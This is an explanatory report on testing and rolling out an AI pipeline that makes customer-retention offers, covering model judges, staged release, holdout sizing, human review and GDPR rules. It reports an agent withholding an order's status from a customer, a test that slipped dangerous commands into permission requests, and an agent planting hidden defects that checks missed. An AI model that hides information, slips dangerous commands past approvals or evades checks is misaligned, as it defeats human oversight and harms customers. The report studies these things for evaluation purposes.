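Ordinary code can check a price or count orders, but it can't easily tell whether an email promises a free month, so testers often use a language model for this. Banerjee and colleagues limit their judge, GPT-5 mini, to the wording of replies, and it can't overrule a failed check on actions or records. It must quote the passage that supports each decision, and a program confirms that the passage exists. This shows that the agent made a statement, but not whether it later contradicted it. In the $15.50 checkout, the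 quotation check worked as designed, but the judge still missed the contradiction.

Mo and colleagues object to using model judges for business tasks because a judge can't detect whether a change reached the database. That is a good reason to check records with code, but it doesn't explain how to grade emails.

The supplier should measure the judge's mistakes before relying on it. Suppose 12 of 600 test emails make a wrong promise. A judge that misses a fifth of bad emails and wrongly rejects 3 percent of good ones would catch about 10 of the 12 and reject about 18 good ones. The measured failure rate would be about 4.5 percent when the true rate is 2 percent, and most of the rejected emails would be fine. Staff can estimate the judge's error rates by grading a random sample of both accepted and rejected emails without seeing its decisions.

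Using the same model for several jobs creates another risk. In CRM-Agent-Bench, GPT-5 mini both plays the customer and grades the replies. If it misinterprets a phrase, it may accept a confusing answer as the customer and then approve the same answer as the judge.

### How test cases differ from real ones

Simulated customers sometimes behave in ways that make a test meaningless. Banerjee and colleagues describe a run with Grok 4.6, outside their main comparison, in which a customer wanted to know the status of an order. The agent asked for a PIN, which the customer's instructions didn't include, so the simulated customer made one up. The agent tried it 18 times. Meanwhile, it looked up the order and found that it had arrived, but never told the customer. The run ended after ten minutes. The agent performed badly, but a customer with a real PIN might never have triggered the repeated attempts.

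Tests can also contain mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in their customer-service benchmark, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. Accuracy was considerably higher on the corrected set. When the supplier's pipeline fails a test, somebody should first read the log to see whether the pipeline or the test was wrong.

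CRM-Agent-Bench, RetailBench, ERPBench and SAP's simulation of up to 200 agents all use invented records, which are usually too tidy. Gruenbaum and colleagues tried to measure this problem with a program that checks for signs of artificial data, such as evenly spaced timestamps or the same number of contacts for every customer. It flagged 55.2 percent of the records in their first version and none after five rounds of changes. However, they made those changes in response to the program's findings, so the final result is weak evidence that the data is realistic. They also acknowledge that text from templates can't match the variety and mistakes of human writing.

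The supplier's own past cases are a better source of test data. It can restore its records to how they stood on the day of an old case, remove personal details and run the pipeline from there. The data will then include real duplicate accounts, half-finished orders and rambling complaint emails. Staff still have to decide what the correct result would have been, because the offer made at the time may have been wrong.

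The overall success rate also depends on the mix of cases. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 94.5 percent of payment tasks and 63.2 percent of support tasks. If a fifth of a firm's cases resembled the support tasks and the rest resembled the payment tasks, the overall rate would be about 88 percent. With an even split, it would be about 79 percent. The supplier should weight its test results by how often each kind of case occurs in its live work, and update the weights when that work changes.

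A simulation also can't show whether an offer keeps customers. In the test, customer 4417 accepts the newer machine because the tester wrote that into the instructions.

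## Trying the pipeline on live data before full release

The coffee supplier eventually has to let the pipeline act on real customers to learn whether its offers keep them. It can limit the harm from mistakes by moving through four stages. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to software that learns by trial and error, recommends a similar order, with full release only after the operator has tested both the monitoring and the way of returning to the old system.

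| Stage | Who acts on customers | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past cases | Nobody | Wrong actions on real, untidy records | How a customer would have responded to a different offer |
| Shadow run | Staff, while software records the pipeline's proposals | Faults in current data and links between systems | Customers' responses, or errors in creating orders |
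| Small release | The pipeline, for a random share of customers | Real responses, complaints and order errors | Rare faults and problems that appear only at full volume |
| Full release | The pipeline, for everyone outside the holdout group | Strain on stock, staff and budgets | Whether retention improved, if there is no holdout group |

Many firms rely mainly on the later stages. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 15 had no fixed set of test tasks with known answers and depended on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which compare randomly chosen groups of live cases.

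### Replaying past cases

The supplier can replay its own past cases from restored records, as described earlier. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service chatbot whose developers check every change this way. The chatbot searches a collection of help articles, ranks the results and has a language model choose one. It logs each stage, so the developers can see where a wrong answer began.

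The search found the right article for about 97 percent of 309 past queries, but the ranking put it first for only 56 percent. Replacing the language model with another changed the final accuracy by less than one percentage point, so the developers retrained the ranking instead. They then replayed 200 conversations they had kept out of development. The share handled correctly rose from 86.5 to 88.5 percent, a difference of only four conversations, which could be due to chance.

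After launch, reviewers judged 89.5 percent of the new chatbot's live sessions correct, compared with 79.0 percent for the old one. Wu and colleagues didn't measure business results.

### Estimating responses from past records

Replaying past cases shows what the pipeline would have offered, but the records contain only customers' responses to what staff actually offered. If staff gave a customer a credit and the pipeline would have offered a service visit, nobody knows whether the visit would have kept the customer.

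For a large group of customers, the supplier can sometimes estimate the answer from cases where staff happened to choose the same action as the pipeline. The standard method is inverse propensity scoring, which gives more weight to cases where that choice was unlikely:

estimated retention = (1 ÷ *N*) × sum of (outcome ÷ probability of the action staff took)

*N* is the number of past cases, and the outcome is 1 if the customer stayed and 0 if not. The sum includes only cases where the two choices match.

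Suppose the pipeline would offer every customer a free service visit. In 1,000 past cases, staff offered visits to 80 percent of customers with complaints and 20 percent of the rest.

| Customers | Past cases | Probability of a visit | Offered a visit | Offered a visit and stayed | Stayed ÷ probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With complaints | 500 | 0.8 | 400 | 280 | 350 |
| Without complaints | 500 | 0.2 | 100 | 90 | 450 |
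| Total | 1,000 | | 500 | 370 | 800 |

The estimate is 800 ÷ 1,000, or 80 percent. A simple average of the 500 customers offered visits gives 74 percent, which is too low because most of them had complaints.

The method fails if staff never offered visits to customers without complaints. The second row would contribute nothing, and the formula would give 35 percent. No correction can fix this, because the records don't show how those customers respond to visits. The method is nearly as unreliable when such offers are rare. If staff had offered visits to 1 percent of these customers, each of the five would have a weight of 100, and one departure would lower the estimate by 10 percentage points.

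The probability of each offer also has to be right, but staff rarely record how they chose. For example, they may have offered visits to people who sounded friendly on the phone without noting it in the database. To prepare for future estimates, the supplier can have software pick at random from the permitted offers in, say, a tenth of cases and record each offer's probability.

Chance can still distort the result. Suppose 110 customers without complaints had been offered visits instead of 100, and 99 of them had stayed. Their retention rate would still be 90 percent, but the overall estimate would rise to 84.5 percent. A common correction is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of *N*, which gives 80.5 percent.

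This correction removes most of the gain reported for the subscription service described earlier. According to *Guardrailed Uplift Targeting*, choosing customers by uplift gave an estimated retention rate of 95.8 percent, compared with 92.4 percent under the old rule. With the correction, the figures are 93.4 and 93.0 percent, so the gain shrinks from 3.4 percentage points to 0.4. These are estimates from an experiment's records, not results from running the new policy on customers.

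### Shadow runs

In a shadow run, the pipeline processes the same live cases as staff, and software records the pipeline's proposals without carrying them out. This can expose faults that tests on old records would miss, such as those caused by a recently renamed database field.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a program that checks an AI agent's output for plausible errors. On its first live day in shadow mode, one check wrongly flagged a star-rating field as suspicious repetition. About ten sources shared that field, so the false alarm would have recurred daily. The developers fixed the problem the same day, and the program raised no alarms in the 26-day trial that followed. This suggests that false alarms had become uncommon, but it doesn't show that the program would catch a real fault, because there may have been no faults during the trial.

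The supplier can compare the pipeline's proposals with what staff decide. *Trace2Policy* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for auditing shipping records, where auditors get the system's suggestions but still review every case. The developers can then check the suggestions against the auditors' decisions without extra reviews. However, seeing a suggestion can influence an auditor's decision, so the supplier's staff should decide before they see the pipeline's proposal.

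A shadow run doesn't test how customers respond to the pipeline's offers, because they receive only the offers that staff make. It also leaves much of the order step untested, since the pipeline creates no orders and reserves no stock.

### A staged release at T-Tech

Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*, report on a system at the company T-Tech that handles support requests in the same software as human operators. T-Tech introduced it in stages:

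1. Logging: software records operators' work, typically for a week or more, and a model learns to predict their next action.
2. Copilot: the model proposes each important action, and an operator accepts or corrects it.
3. Calibration: a second model, trained on those responses, estimates whether an operator would accept an action. The system carries out actions that score above a threshold, but a person reviews every case before it closes.
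4. Automation: cases whose actions all score highly enough can run from start to finish without a person.

The threshold is set to meet a target, such as that operators would accept 90 percent of the important actions the system carries out. In the copilot stage, operators accepted 92 percent of proposed transfers to a colleague and 87 percent of proposed clicks, but only 51 percent of written messages.

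Operators sometimes reject acceptable proposals. From samples of 9,370 rejections, Borovkov and colleagues estimate that 43 percent were model errors, while 37 percent involved acceptable actions, such as a message that the operator wanted to soften. The coffee supplier should therefore have someone read a sample of disagreements before treating the disagreement rate as an error rate.

T-Tech then ran three live A/B tests, assigning customers to groups at random.

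| Comparison | Customers per group | Length | Operator time per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff alone, then automation | 15,500 | 7 days | 227 to 139 seconds (39% less) |
| Older chatbot, then automation | 77,000 | 32 days | 125 to 105 seconds (16% less) |
| Automation with a final human check, then without | 17,000 | 7 days | 188 to 150 seconds (20% less) |

Borovkov and colleagues give the last reduction as 25 percent, which doesn't match the times they report. In the first test, 45 percent of sessions ran without an operator. Each day, quality reviewers scored a random sample of 400 chats on a scale from 0 to 100, and they found no significant difference between the groups.

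An average score can hide rare but serious mistakes. If 1 percent of chats went from a perfect score to zero, the average would fall by one point, and the comparison would probably miss that fall if each group supplied 400 chats a day for a week. The 45 percent also includes sessions in which the customer stopped replying, so a customer who gave up could count as a successful automation.

### Release to a small share of customers

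If the supplier gives the pipeline a random 10 percent of its customers, about 60 cases a week will produce real offers and orders. The customers have to be chosen at random, because a pipeline that received only the easy ones would look better than it is. *A/B Agent* (2026) describes tests of product recommendations in which each new version runs on 10 percent of live traffic and is compared with a control group of equal size.

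Common faults show up quickly at this scale, but rare ones don't. A fault that affects 2 percent of cases has a 70 percent chance of appearing within a week, while one that affects 0.1 percent has a 6 percent chance. Conflicts over stock will also be rarer than at full volume, because about four customers will be competing for the newer machines instead of 40.

The supplier should first check the experiment with an A/A test, which treats both groups identically and confirms that their measured results don't differ by more than chance. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Selling in the Wild*, describes an A/A test run on 100 websites before a sales agent went live, which two sites failed. In the main trial, each returning visitor stayed in the same group. The supplier also needs to keep each customer in one group, because it handles about three cases per customer each year and randomizing each case separately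 could put the same customer in both groups.

Tannenbaum, who works for the company that makes the agent, reports that it raised revenue per visitor by 10.0 percent in a trial with 14.8 million visitors. The revenue figure is meant to subtract refunds up to 30 October 2026, but the paper dates from that month, so some of those refunds may not have been subtracted.

### How large the holdout group has to be

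To measure retention, the supplier should randomly hold out some of the customers whom the selection step picked and compare them with all the others it picked, including those whose cases later stopped because a machine was out of stock. Dropping those cases would make the two groups no longer alike.

Suppose 20 percent of selected customers would leave without an offer, and the supplier wants to detect a fall to 17 percent. The usual formula for two equal groups is:

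customers per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.20 × 0.80 + 0.17 × 0.83] ÷ (0.20 − 0.17)² ≈ 2,620

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The products in brackets measure how much each group's result varies by chance.

The trial needs about 5,240 customers, more than half of the supplier's total. At 600 cases a week, enrolling them would take nearly nine weeks if no customer appeared twice, and the supplier would then have to wait for the period over which it measures churn. If the offers work, the holdout group will lose about 79 customers whom the pipeline would have kept. Losing them would reduce margin by roughly $94,000 a year, less the money saved on offers.

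A smaller holdout leaves fewer customers without the pipeline but gives a less precise estimate of its effect. With 1,000 customers held out and 9,000 in the pipeline, the supplier could reliably detect only a fall in churn of about 3.7 percentage points or more. To detect a fall from 20 to 19 percent, it would need about 24,600 customers per group, far more than it has.

The inconclusive trial at Wantedly Visit, a job-matching platform, was too small to rule out a real effect of the size it observed. Ute and colleagues had about 20,000 users in each group and found 4.3 percent lower odds of leaving. If 20 percent of users normally left, that would be a fall to 19.3 percent, and detecting it reliably would take about 51,000 users per group.

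The supplier should also set the date of the final analysis in advance. If it checked the results at ten evenly spaced points and stopped at the first significant difference, the chance of a false positive would rise from 5 to about 19 percent.

### When every order is correct and nobody stays

Suppose 20 percent of customers in each group leave during the trial. The pipeline may still have chosen permitted offers, charged the right prices and created exactly one order per case. But if its offers went to customers who would have stayed anyway, it retained nobody, and at $60 per case the supplier would spend $1.87 million a year, about 16 percent of its margin.

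Even a real fall of three percentage points would lose money, because a $60 offer needs an uplift of five points to break even.

*Sustained Impact of Agentic Personalisation in Marketing* (2026), by Jeunen, Hanna and Wheeler, reports a live deployment in which activity increased much more than business results. All three work for Aampe, which supplies the system. The 11-month trial covered 8.8 million inactive users of a delivery app. Agents chose the content and timing of messages for a random 90 percent of users, while the other 10 percent still got the app's usual messages. Marketers supplied and adjusted the content for the first four months, and then the agents worked alone for seven months with a fixed library.

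| Change relative to the usual messages | Marketers involved | Agents alone |
|---|---|---|
| Days when a user opened the app from a notification | +65.3% | +57% |
| Days with any positive engagement | +2.8% | +2.4% |
| Days with a conversion, such as a purchase | +0.3% (±0.24) | +0.2% (±0.27) |

When the agents worked alone, the margin of error for their effect on conversions included zero, although their results looked very good on clicks alone. All the measured gains declined towards the end of the trial. Jeunen and colleagues conclude that marketers add value, but no group kept its marketers for the last seven months, so the decline could have other causes.

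Tests of other deployments measured staff's work rather than its business results. *SHERLOCK* (2025) reports that an AI assistant for fraud reviewers at the retailer JD.com cut the average review from 15.2 to 3.1 minutes in a randomised test, but this doesn't show that reviewers caught more fraud. T-Tech's tests measured operator time and quality scores, not whether customers stayed.

### Full release and monitoring

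Once every customer is in the pipeline, the coffee supplier has nobody left to compare them with. *COTTI* (2026) describes a recommendation system that raised the conversion rate by 3.14 percent in a ten-day test on a quarter of live traffic in December 2025. The developers released it to all traffic two days after the test ended and kept plotting its improvement, but they acknowledge that a full release has no control group. Christmas shopping alone could change the figures in December. The supplier should permanently keep a small holdout group of customers outside the pipeline for comparison.

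It also needs faster signals, because churn takes months to measure. The levels below are invented, and real ones would have to come from its own earlier stages.

| Signal | Normal level | Stop condition | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate: proposals that staff change, where they still review cases | 5% | Above 10% for a week | Unreviewed cases with the same offer |
| Reversal rate: orders and credits that staff later undo | 1% | Above 3% | New orders of that type |
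| Discounts and credits per run | $6,000 | Above $8,000 | The run, before any offers go out |
| Drift: share of customers above the contact threshold | 6% | Below 4% or above 9% | The run, before any offers go out |
| Random audit of 50 unreviewed cases a week | 0 or 1 wrong | 2 or more wrong | All unreviewed cases |

Override rates don't cover cases that nobody reviews. Reversals do, but only when somebody notices the mistake. Customers will probably complain if they pay too much, but may not if they pay too little. The spending alarm is set below the hard limit of $10,000 because a run's spending can be far from normal without exceeding that limit.

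Random audits find errors that customers don't report. Two of the teams in Pan and colleagues' interviews send low-confidence answers to experts and also check a random sample of high-confidence ones. At the supplier, 300 audited cases over six weeks with no errors would be enough to claim an error rate below about 1 percent, if errors are independent and the rate is stable.

Stop conditions will sometimes stop a healthy pipeline. With a true error rate of 1 percent, the audit rule in the table would stop the pipeline in about 9 percent of weeks. If the error rate rose to 10 percent, it would do so in 97 percent of weeks. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends setting stopping criteria before a limited release. Otherwise, a team that wants to launch can explain away each bad week.

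A serious problem in one group can have little effect on the overall figures. If the error rate rises from 2 to 20 percent in a group that makes up 5 percent of cases, the overall rate increases by only 0.9 percentage points. T-Tech monitors each type of support request separately. When an alarm goes off for one type, software returns only that type to copilot mode, where operators approve every important action. T-Tech then retrains the models on recent cases and recalibrates the threshold before turning automation back on. Rare types of request stay in copilot mode until there is enough data to set a reliable threshold.

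Investigating a stop requires complete records. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends keeping logs of an agent's steps for at least as long as the rollout lasts. The supplier should keep these logs until it knows which customers left.

A new version of the language model calls for new tests, even if the supplier has changed nothing else. One team told Pan and colleagues that it kept old models running because newer ones could break its workflows. *AURA* (2026) describes a system that diagnoses faults in recommendation software. Its developers keep every version of their prompts and compare results with past ones before upgrading.

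The supplier can replay the same cases with the old and new models and read every case where the result changed. Comparing averages isn't enough, because the new model may fix ten cases and break ten others without changing the average. The supplier can then run the new model in shadow while the old one continues to serve customers, and start again with a small release.

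## What human reviewers catch

A human reviewer is a step in the pipeline, and the coffee supplier can measure the reviewer's errors as it would those of any other step. The example below uses the earlier week in which 52 of 600 cases are wrong.

| Measure | Definition | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Wrong cases the reviewer stops ÷ all wrong cases | 21 of 52, or 40% |
| False-alarm rate | Correct cases the reviewer stops ÷ all correct cases | 27 of 548, or 5% |
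| Cost | Staff time spent on review | 5 minutes a case, or 50 hours a week |
| Delay | Time between the pipeline's proposal and the reviewer's decision | Up to seven working days with one reviewer |

One person can review 96 cases in an eight-hour day, so a run of 600 takes until the seventh working day. The next run arrives before then, so the backlog grows by 120 cases a week. Stock and prices can change while a case waits, so the pipeline has to check them again after approval.

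A reviewer's approval rate is a poor measure of the share of errors they catch. In the example, the reviewer approves 92 percent of cases. Someone who stopped 48 cases at random would have the same approval rate but catch only about four of the 52 errors.

### Planting known errors

To measure the catch rate, the supplier can take cases that the pipeline handled correctly, introduce one error into each, and mix them unmarked into the reviewer's queue. For example, it might swap the customer number or delete the repeated repairs from a summary. Ordinary code must discard the planted cases afterwards, whatever the reviewer decides. To measure the false-alarm rate, the supplier can take a second, more careful look at the real cases that the reviewer rejected.

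If the reviewer catches 40 of 100 planted errors, the true catch rate is probably between 30 and 50 percent. Planting all 100 in one week would inflate the result, because it would raise the share of wrong cases from about 9 to 22 percent, and people find errors more readily when errors are common. Planting ten a week for ten weeks would hardly change that share.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of blood. When 10 percent of the images showed such cells, the students missed an average of 51.1 percent of those images. They missed a smaller share when the cells were more common. Taking the majority view of seven students raised the miss rate, since a majority vote usually won't catch an error that most people overlook.

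The supplier should also report catch rates by type of error. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from companies' emissions tables. The researchers had planted the errors.

| Planted error | Share caught | Equivalent at the coffee supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% | A charge of $126 instead of $162 |
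| Right number from the wrong row or year | about 77% | Last year's price |
| Number that breaks a written rule | 31% | A discount for a customer who doesn't qualify |

People were best at catching errors that ordinary code could find by comparing the figure with the system of record, and worst at catching errors that required understanding a rule. The participants had only a short tutorial, so staff who know the supplier's rules might do better, but the supplier would need to test them with its own planted errors to find out.

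Participants rejected fewer figures when they had to supply the right figure for each one they rejected. They missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 percent instead of 66. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it.

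### When people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Expertise reduces it but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 percent.

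Other studies have found much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made 560 assessments with AI support after first giving their own estimate. They abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice 38 times (about 7 percent) and corrected a mistake of their own 29 times. The 560 include assessments where the advice was right, so the rate for wrong advice must be higher. Time pressure didn't change how often they followed wrong advice, but it made the resulting errors larger. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that 9.0 percent of one sample and 3.9 percent of another switched to a wrong answer that an AI recommended, and that rejecting correct advice was more common.

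In both of these studies, people committed to an answer before they saw the advice, which may have protected them. The tasks differ too much from the one in the mammogram experiment to be sure. The supplier could test this by having reviewers choose an offer for some cases before they see the pipeline's choice, then comparing how often they catch planted errors in those cases and in the rest.

Explanations can make the problem better or worse. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without help or with advice from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, 12.2 percentage points ahead of those without help. But they followed about 30 percent of the model's wrong diagnoses, about the same share as those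 who saw only a diagnosis. Part of their gain in accuracy may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 15 when it didn't.

A third format listed five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each. Radiologists who saw this list adopted a wrong first entry in 63 to 80 percent of cases. A scoring table that shows reviewers the rejected offers alongside the chosen one might have a similar effect, so the supplier should test it with planted errors before relying on it.

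Redesigning the screen doesn't necessarily help reviewers catch more errors either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people judged whether a web-browsing agent's answers were right. Half the answers came with the agent's usual log, and half with a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Accuracy was 73 percent with the log and 77 percent with the new display, but the reported figures imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each, and that the improvement came from two fewer false alarms. They found errors faster with the new display, but when they missed one, they were more confident that the answer was right.

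In an earlier test in the same paper, one participant asked the agent to add garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The log listed three items in the cart and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. The coffee supplier's review screen should therefore show the order from the system of record, not the agent's account of it.

### Whether review improves on the pipeline alone

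*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary. But in the experiments that also tested AI alone, people with AI did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by about a third of a standard deviation. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples, so individual figures may contain mistakes. The pattern matches the researchers' 2024 analysis, which covered mostly older kinds of AI.

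Review can make results worse, as the example at the start of this section shows. Suppose the reviewer replaces every rejected proposal with their own choice, which fixes the 21 cases where the pipeline was wrong but introduces errors in the 27 false alarms. The number of wrong cases would rise from 52 to 58. The supplier should therefore compare reviewed cases with unreviewed ones, as well as with what staff used to do unaided.

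### Approving an agent's actions

The largest test of people approving agents' actions comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announces that an automatic check is replacing most manual approvals in the company's programming agent. In the test, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced the text of one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The automatic check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

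The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the automatic check allowed, so adding their refusals to the check would have raised the catch rate only slightly, to 89.6 percent. Anthropic doesn't give the check's false-alarm rate in this test, so the high catch rate could partly come from blocking harmless commands.

The testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. This is consistent with approval fatigue, where people stop paying attention to requests after approving many of them. Testers who reached 50 requests may have been those who clicked fastest, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline.

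Anthropic reports that people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests in ordinary use. They could be right to do so if nearly all the requests are safe. However, 62 percent of users had turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which control the computer directly. This is stronger evidence that people don't want to judge each action. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, described earlier, found that experienced users approved more actions automatically. Anthropic notes that manual approval was the default, so part of that trend may reflect users changing the setting to suit themselves. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 50.5 percent of the software practitioners surveyed said they set limits on an agent in advance.

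A smaller experiment tested errors that are harder to see. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people build short programs with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect the supplied checks didn't detect. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects (39 percent). In 79 percent of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor way to decide which approvals need a second review.

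The participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent had visibly failed on the previous task, but only one of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. The second figure comes from only six people. If the effect is real, a reviewer at the supplier might stay alert for only a case or two after finding a bad order.

### From code to orders and discounts

The supplier shouldn't assume that its staff would catch 13.6 percent of bad orders. The testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, while an account manager may know the customer and have to deal with the complaint. An order for one coffee machine is also easier to read than a shell command. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found little or no automation bias in seven studies where experts did tasks that matched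 their work.

In other ways, reviewing orders is harder. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, but the supplier may not learn for months that an offer went to the wrong customer. Dissanayake and colleagues found that advanced programmers caught 57 percent of hidden defects and beginners 17 percent, while experience with AI agents made no difference. The supplier should therefore choose reviewers for their knowledge of customers and pricing rules. Reviewers also tended to accept plausible errors in the mammogram and emissions experiments, so they probably do the same with orders, though perhaps not at the same rates.

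### Four forms of review

Approving every case is only one way to use a reviewer's time.

| Form of review | Errors it can reveal | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every case | Anything visible in a single case | Faults that make every case wrong in the same way |
| Review exceptions that software flags | The kinds of error the software looks for | Errors for which nobody wrote a check |
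| Audit a random sample | Any kind of error, including unexpected ones | Most individual errors, because few cases are in the sample |
| Approve a batch from summary statistics | Shared faults that shift a total or an average | Single wrong cases |

Suppose software flags 60 of the supplier's 600 cases, including 26 of the 52 wrong ones. A reviewer who knows what to look for might catch 80 percent of those 26, or 21. That is as many as in the earlier example, but the review takes five hours instead of 50. The other 26 wrong cases would go through unreviewed.

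Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated this choice with records from the US food assistance programme. In one version, reviewers searched the cases with the highest predicted risk. In another, they first checked specific discrepancies that an AI flagged, in order of risk, then searched risky cases without flags. Under the main assumptions, searching by risk alone cost about seven times as much as the combined method.

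The simulation assumes the catch rates instead of measuring them. In it, the AI flags 80 percent of the errors it could detect, and a reviewer who checks a flag takes five minutes and corrects 80 percent of real errors. Checking one part of an unflagged case takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time. Chohlas-Wood reports that the cost advantage persisted across a wide range of assumptions, but how well an AI can flag these errors remains largely unproven.

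Flags also miss errors that leave no trace in the file, such as income from a job the applicant never mentioned. The programme's random audits can catch these because auditors interview households again and collect new information. The supplier's auditors could similarly phone a few customers each week, and might learn, for example, that a customer who accepted a training session had actually wanted a machine that didn't leak.

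Batch approval is well suited to catching faults like the outdated price table described earlier. People may also pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval but only 3 percent of individual requests. Users may have rejected some sound plans as a matter of taste, so the figures don't show that people catch more errors in plans. The batch summary should include the largest discount and the number of orders per customer, because an average discount of $10 would look normal even if one customer had received $500 by mistake.

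### Changes that raised the catch rate

Low catch rates result partly from how organisations set up the work. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 people on a platform for labelling medical images, where 20 percent of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. Participants also labelled images with known answers and received feedback on them. When half of those feedback images showed cancerous cells instead of 20 percent, participants missed fewer cancerous cells in the unlabelled images but raised more false alarms. The supplier could likewise give feedback on its planted errors by telling reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. It should then measure the catch rate on other planted errors, without feedback.

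Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses, but only when the researchers combined several people's answers. When 20 percent of feedback images showed cancerous cells, groups of nine giving yes-or-no answers missed 28 percent of the cancerous cells. When people gave probabilities and software corrected for their habit of guessing too low, groups of nine missed about 9 percent, with a false-alarm rate of about 3 percent. Individuals missed about as many cells with either type of answer, so the supplier would probably gain little from asking a single reviewer for a probability, and nine reviewers per order would cost too much.

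Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results of their first three tasks before they began the next three. The share of hidden defects they caught rose from 28 to 51 percent. Every participant got this feedback, so practice may account for some of the increase.

Dividing the work between people and AI may also help. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results in experiments where each handled different parts of a task, although those experiments may have differed in other ways. At the supplier, code could compare every price, quantity and customer number with the system of record, and the reviewer could then judge whether a free service visit makes sense for a customer whose machine has had three failed repairs.

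## Where the law requires human involvement or disclosure

The law sometimes limits a firm's choice about whether to put a person in its pipeline. Data-protection laws in the EU, the UK and California regulate some decisions that software makes about people, and other laws require firms to tell customers about their use of AI or pricing algorithms. Many of these laws protect only individuals. Most of the coffee supplier's customers are companies, which the rules on automated decisions don't cover, but a self-employed accountant who rents a machine is legally an individual. The examples below assume a customer like the accountant.

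### The EU's rule on solely automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 applies when software alone makes a decision about a person and that decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

In a pipeline it can be hard to tell which step makes the decision. The EU Court of Justice dealt with this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if another firm "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract with the person.

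The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU relied on this finding, so it is unclear how much weight a score needs before it counts as a decision. For the coffee supplier, adding an employee at the last step may not be enough if that employee nearly always follows the score. A vendor that only sells scores could also be covered.

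According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions*, the court treated Article 22 as a general ban that applies even if nobody objects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A firm that relies on the contract or on consent must still let the person give their view, contest the decision and have an employee step in. It therefore needs someone who can reconsider a case on request, but it doesn't have to review every case in advance.

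The law is unsettled on when an automated decision is "necessary" for a contract, since an employee could nearly always make the same decision more slowly. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR so that a decision could qualify as necessary even if a person could make it. EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making* lists the original article as still in force.

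### A discount, a refusal of credit and a closed account

A retention discount probably falls outside Article 22, because it lowers the customer's bill, and a customer who doesn't get one keeps the price they agreed to. But Europe's data-protection authorities warn in their guidance that personalised pricing could have a significant effect if it made a product unaffordable for someone. The CJEU has not settled whether withholding a discount could ever have such an effect.

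Refusing credit terms, such as 30 days to pay an invoice, is much more likely to count as a significant decision. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Merely asking for payment in advance is less certain to count, because the customer can still get the machine.

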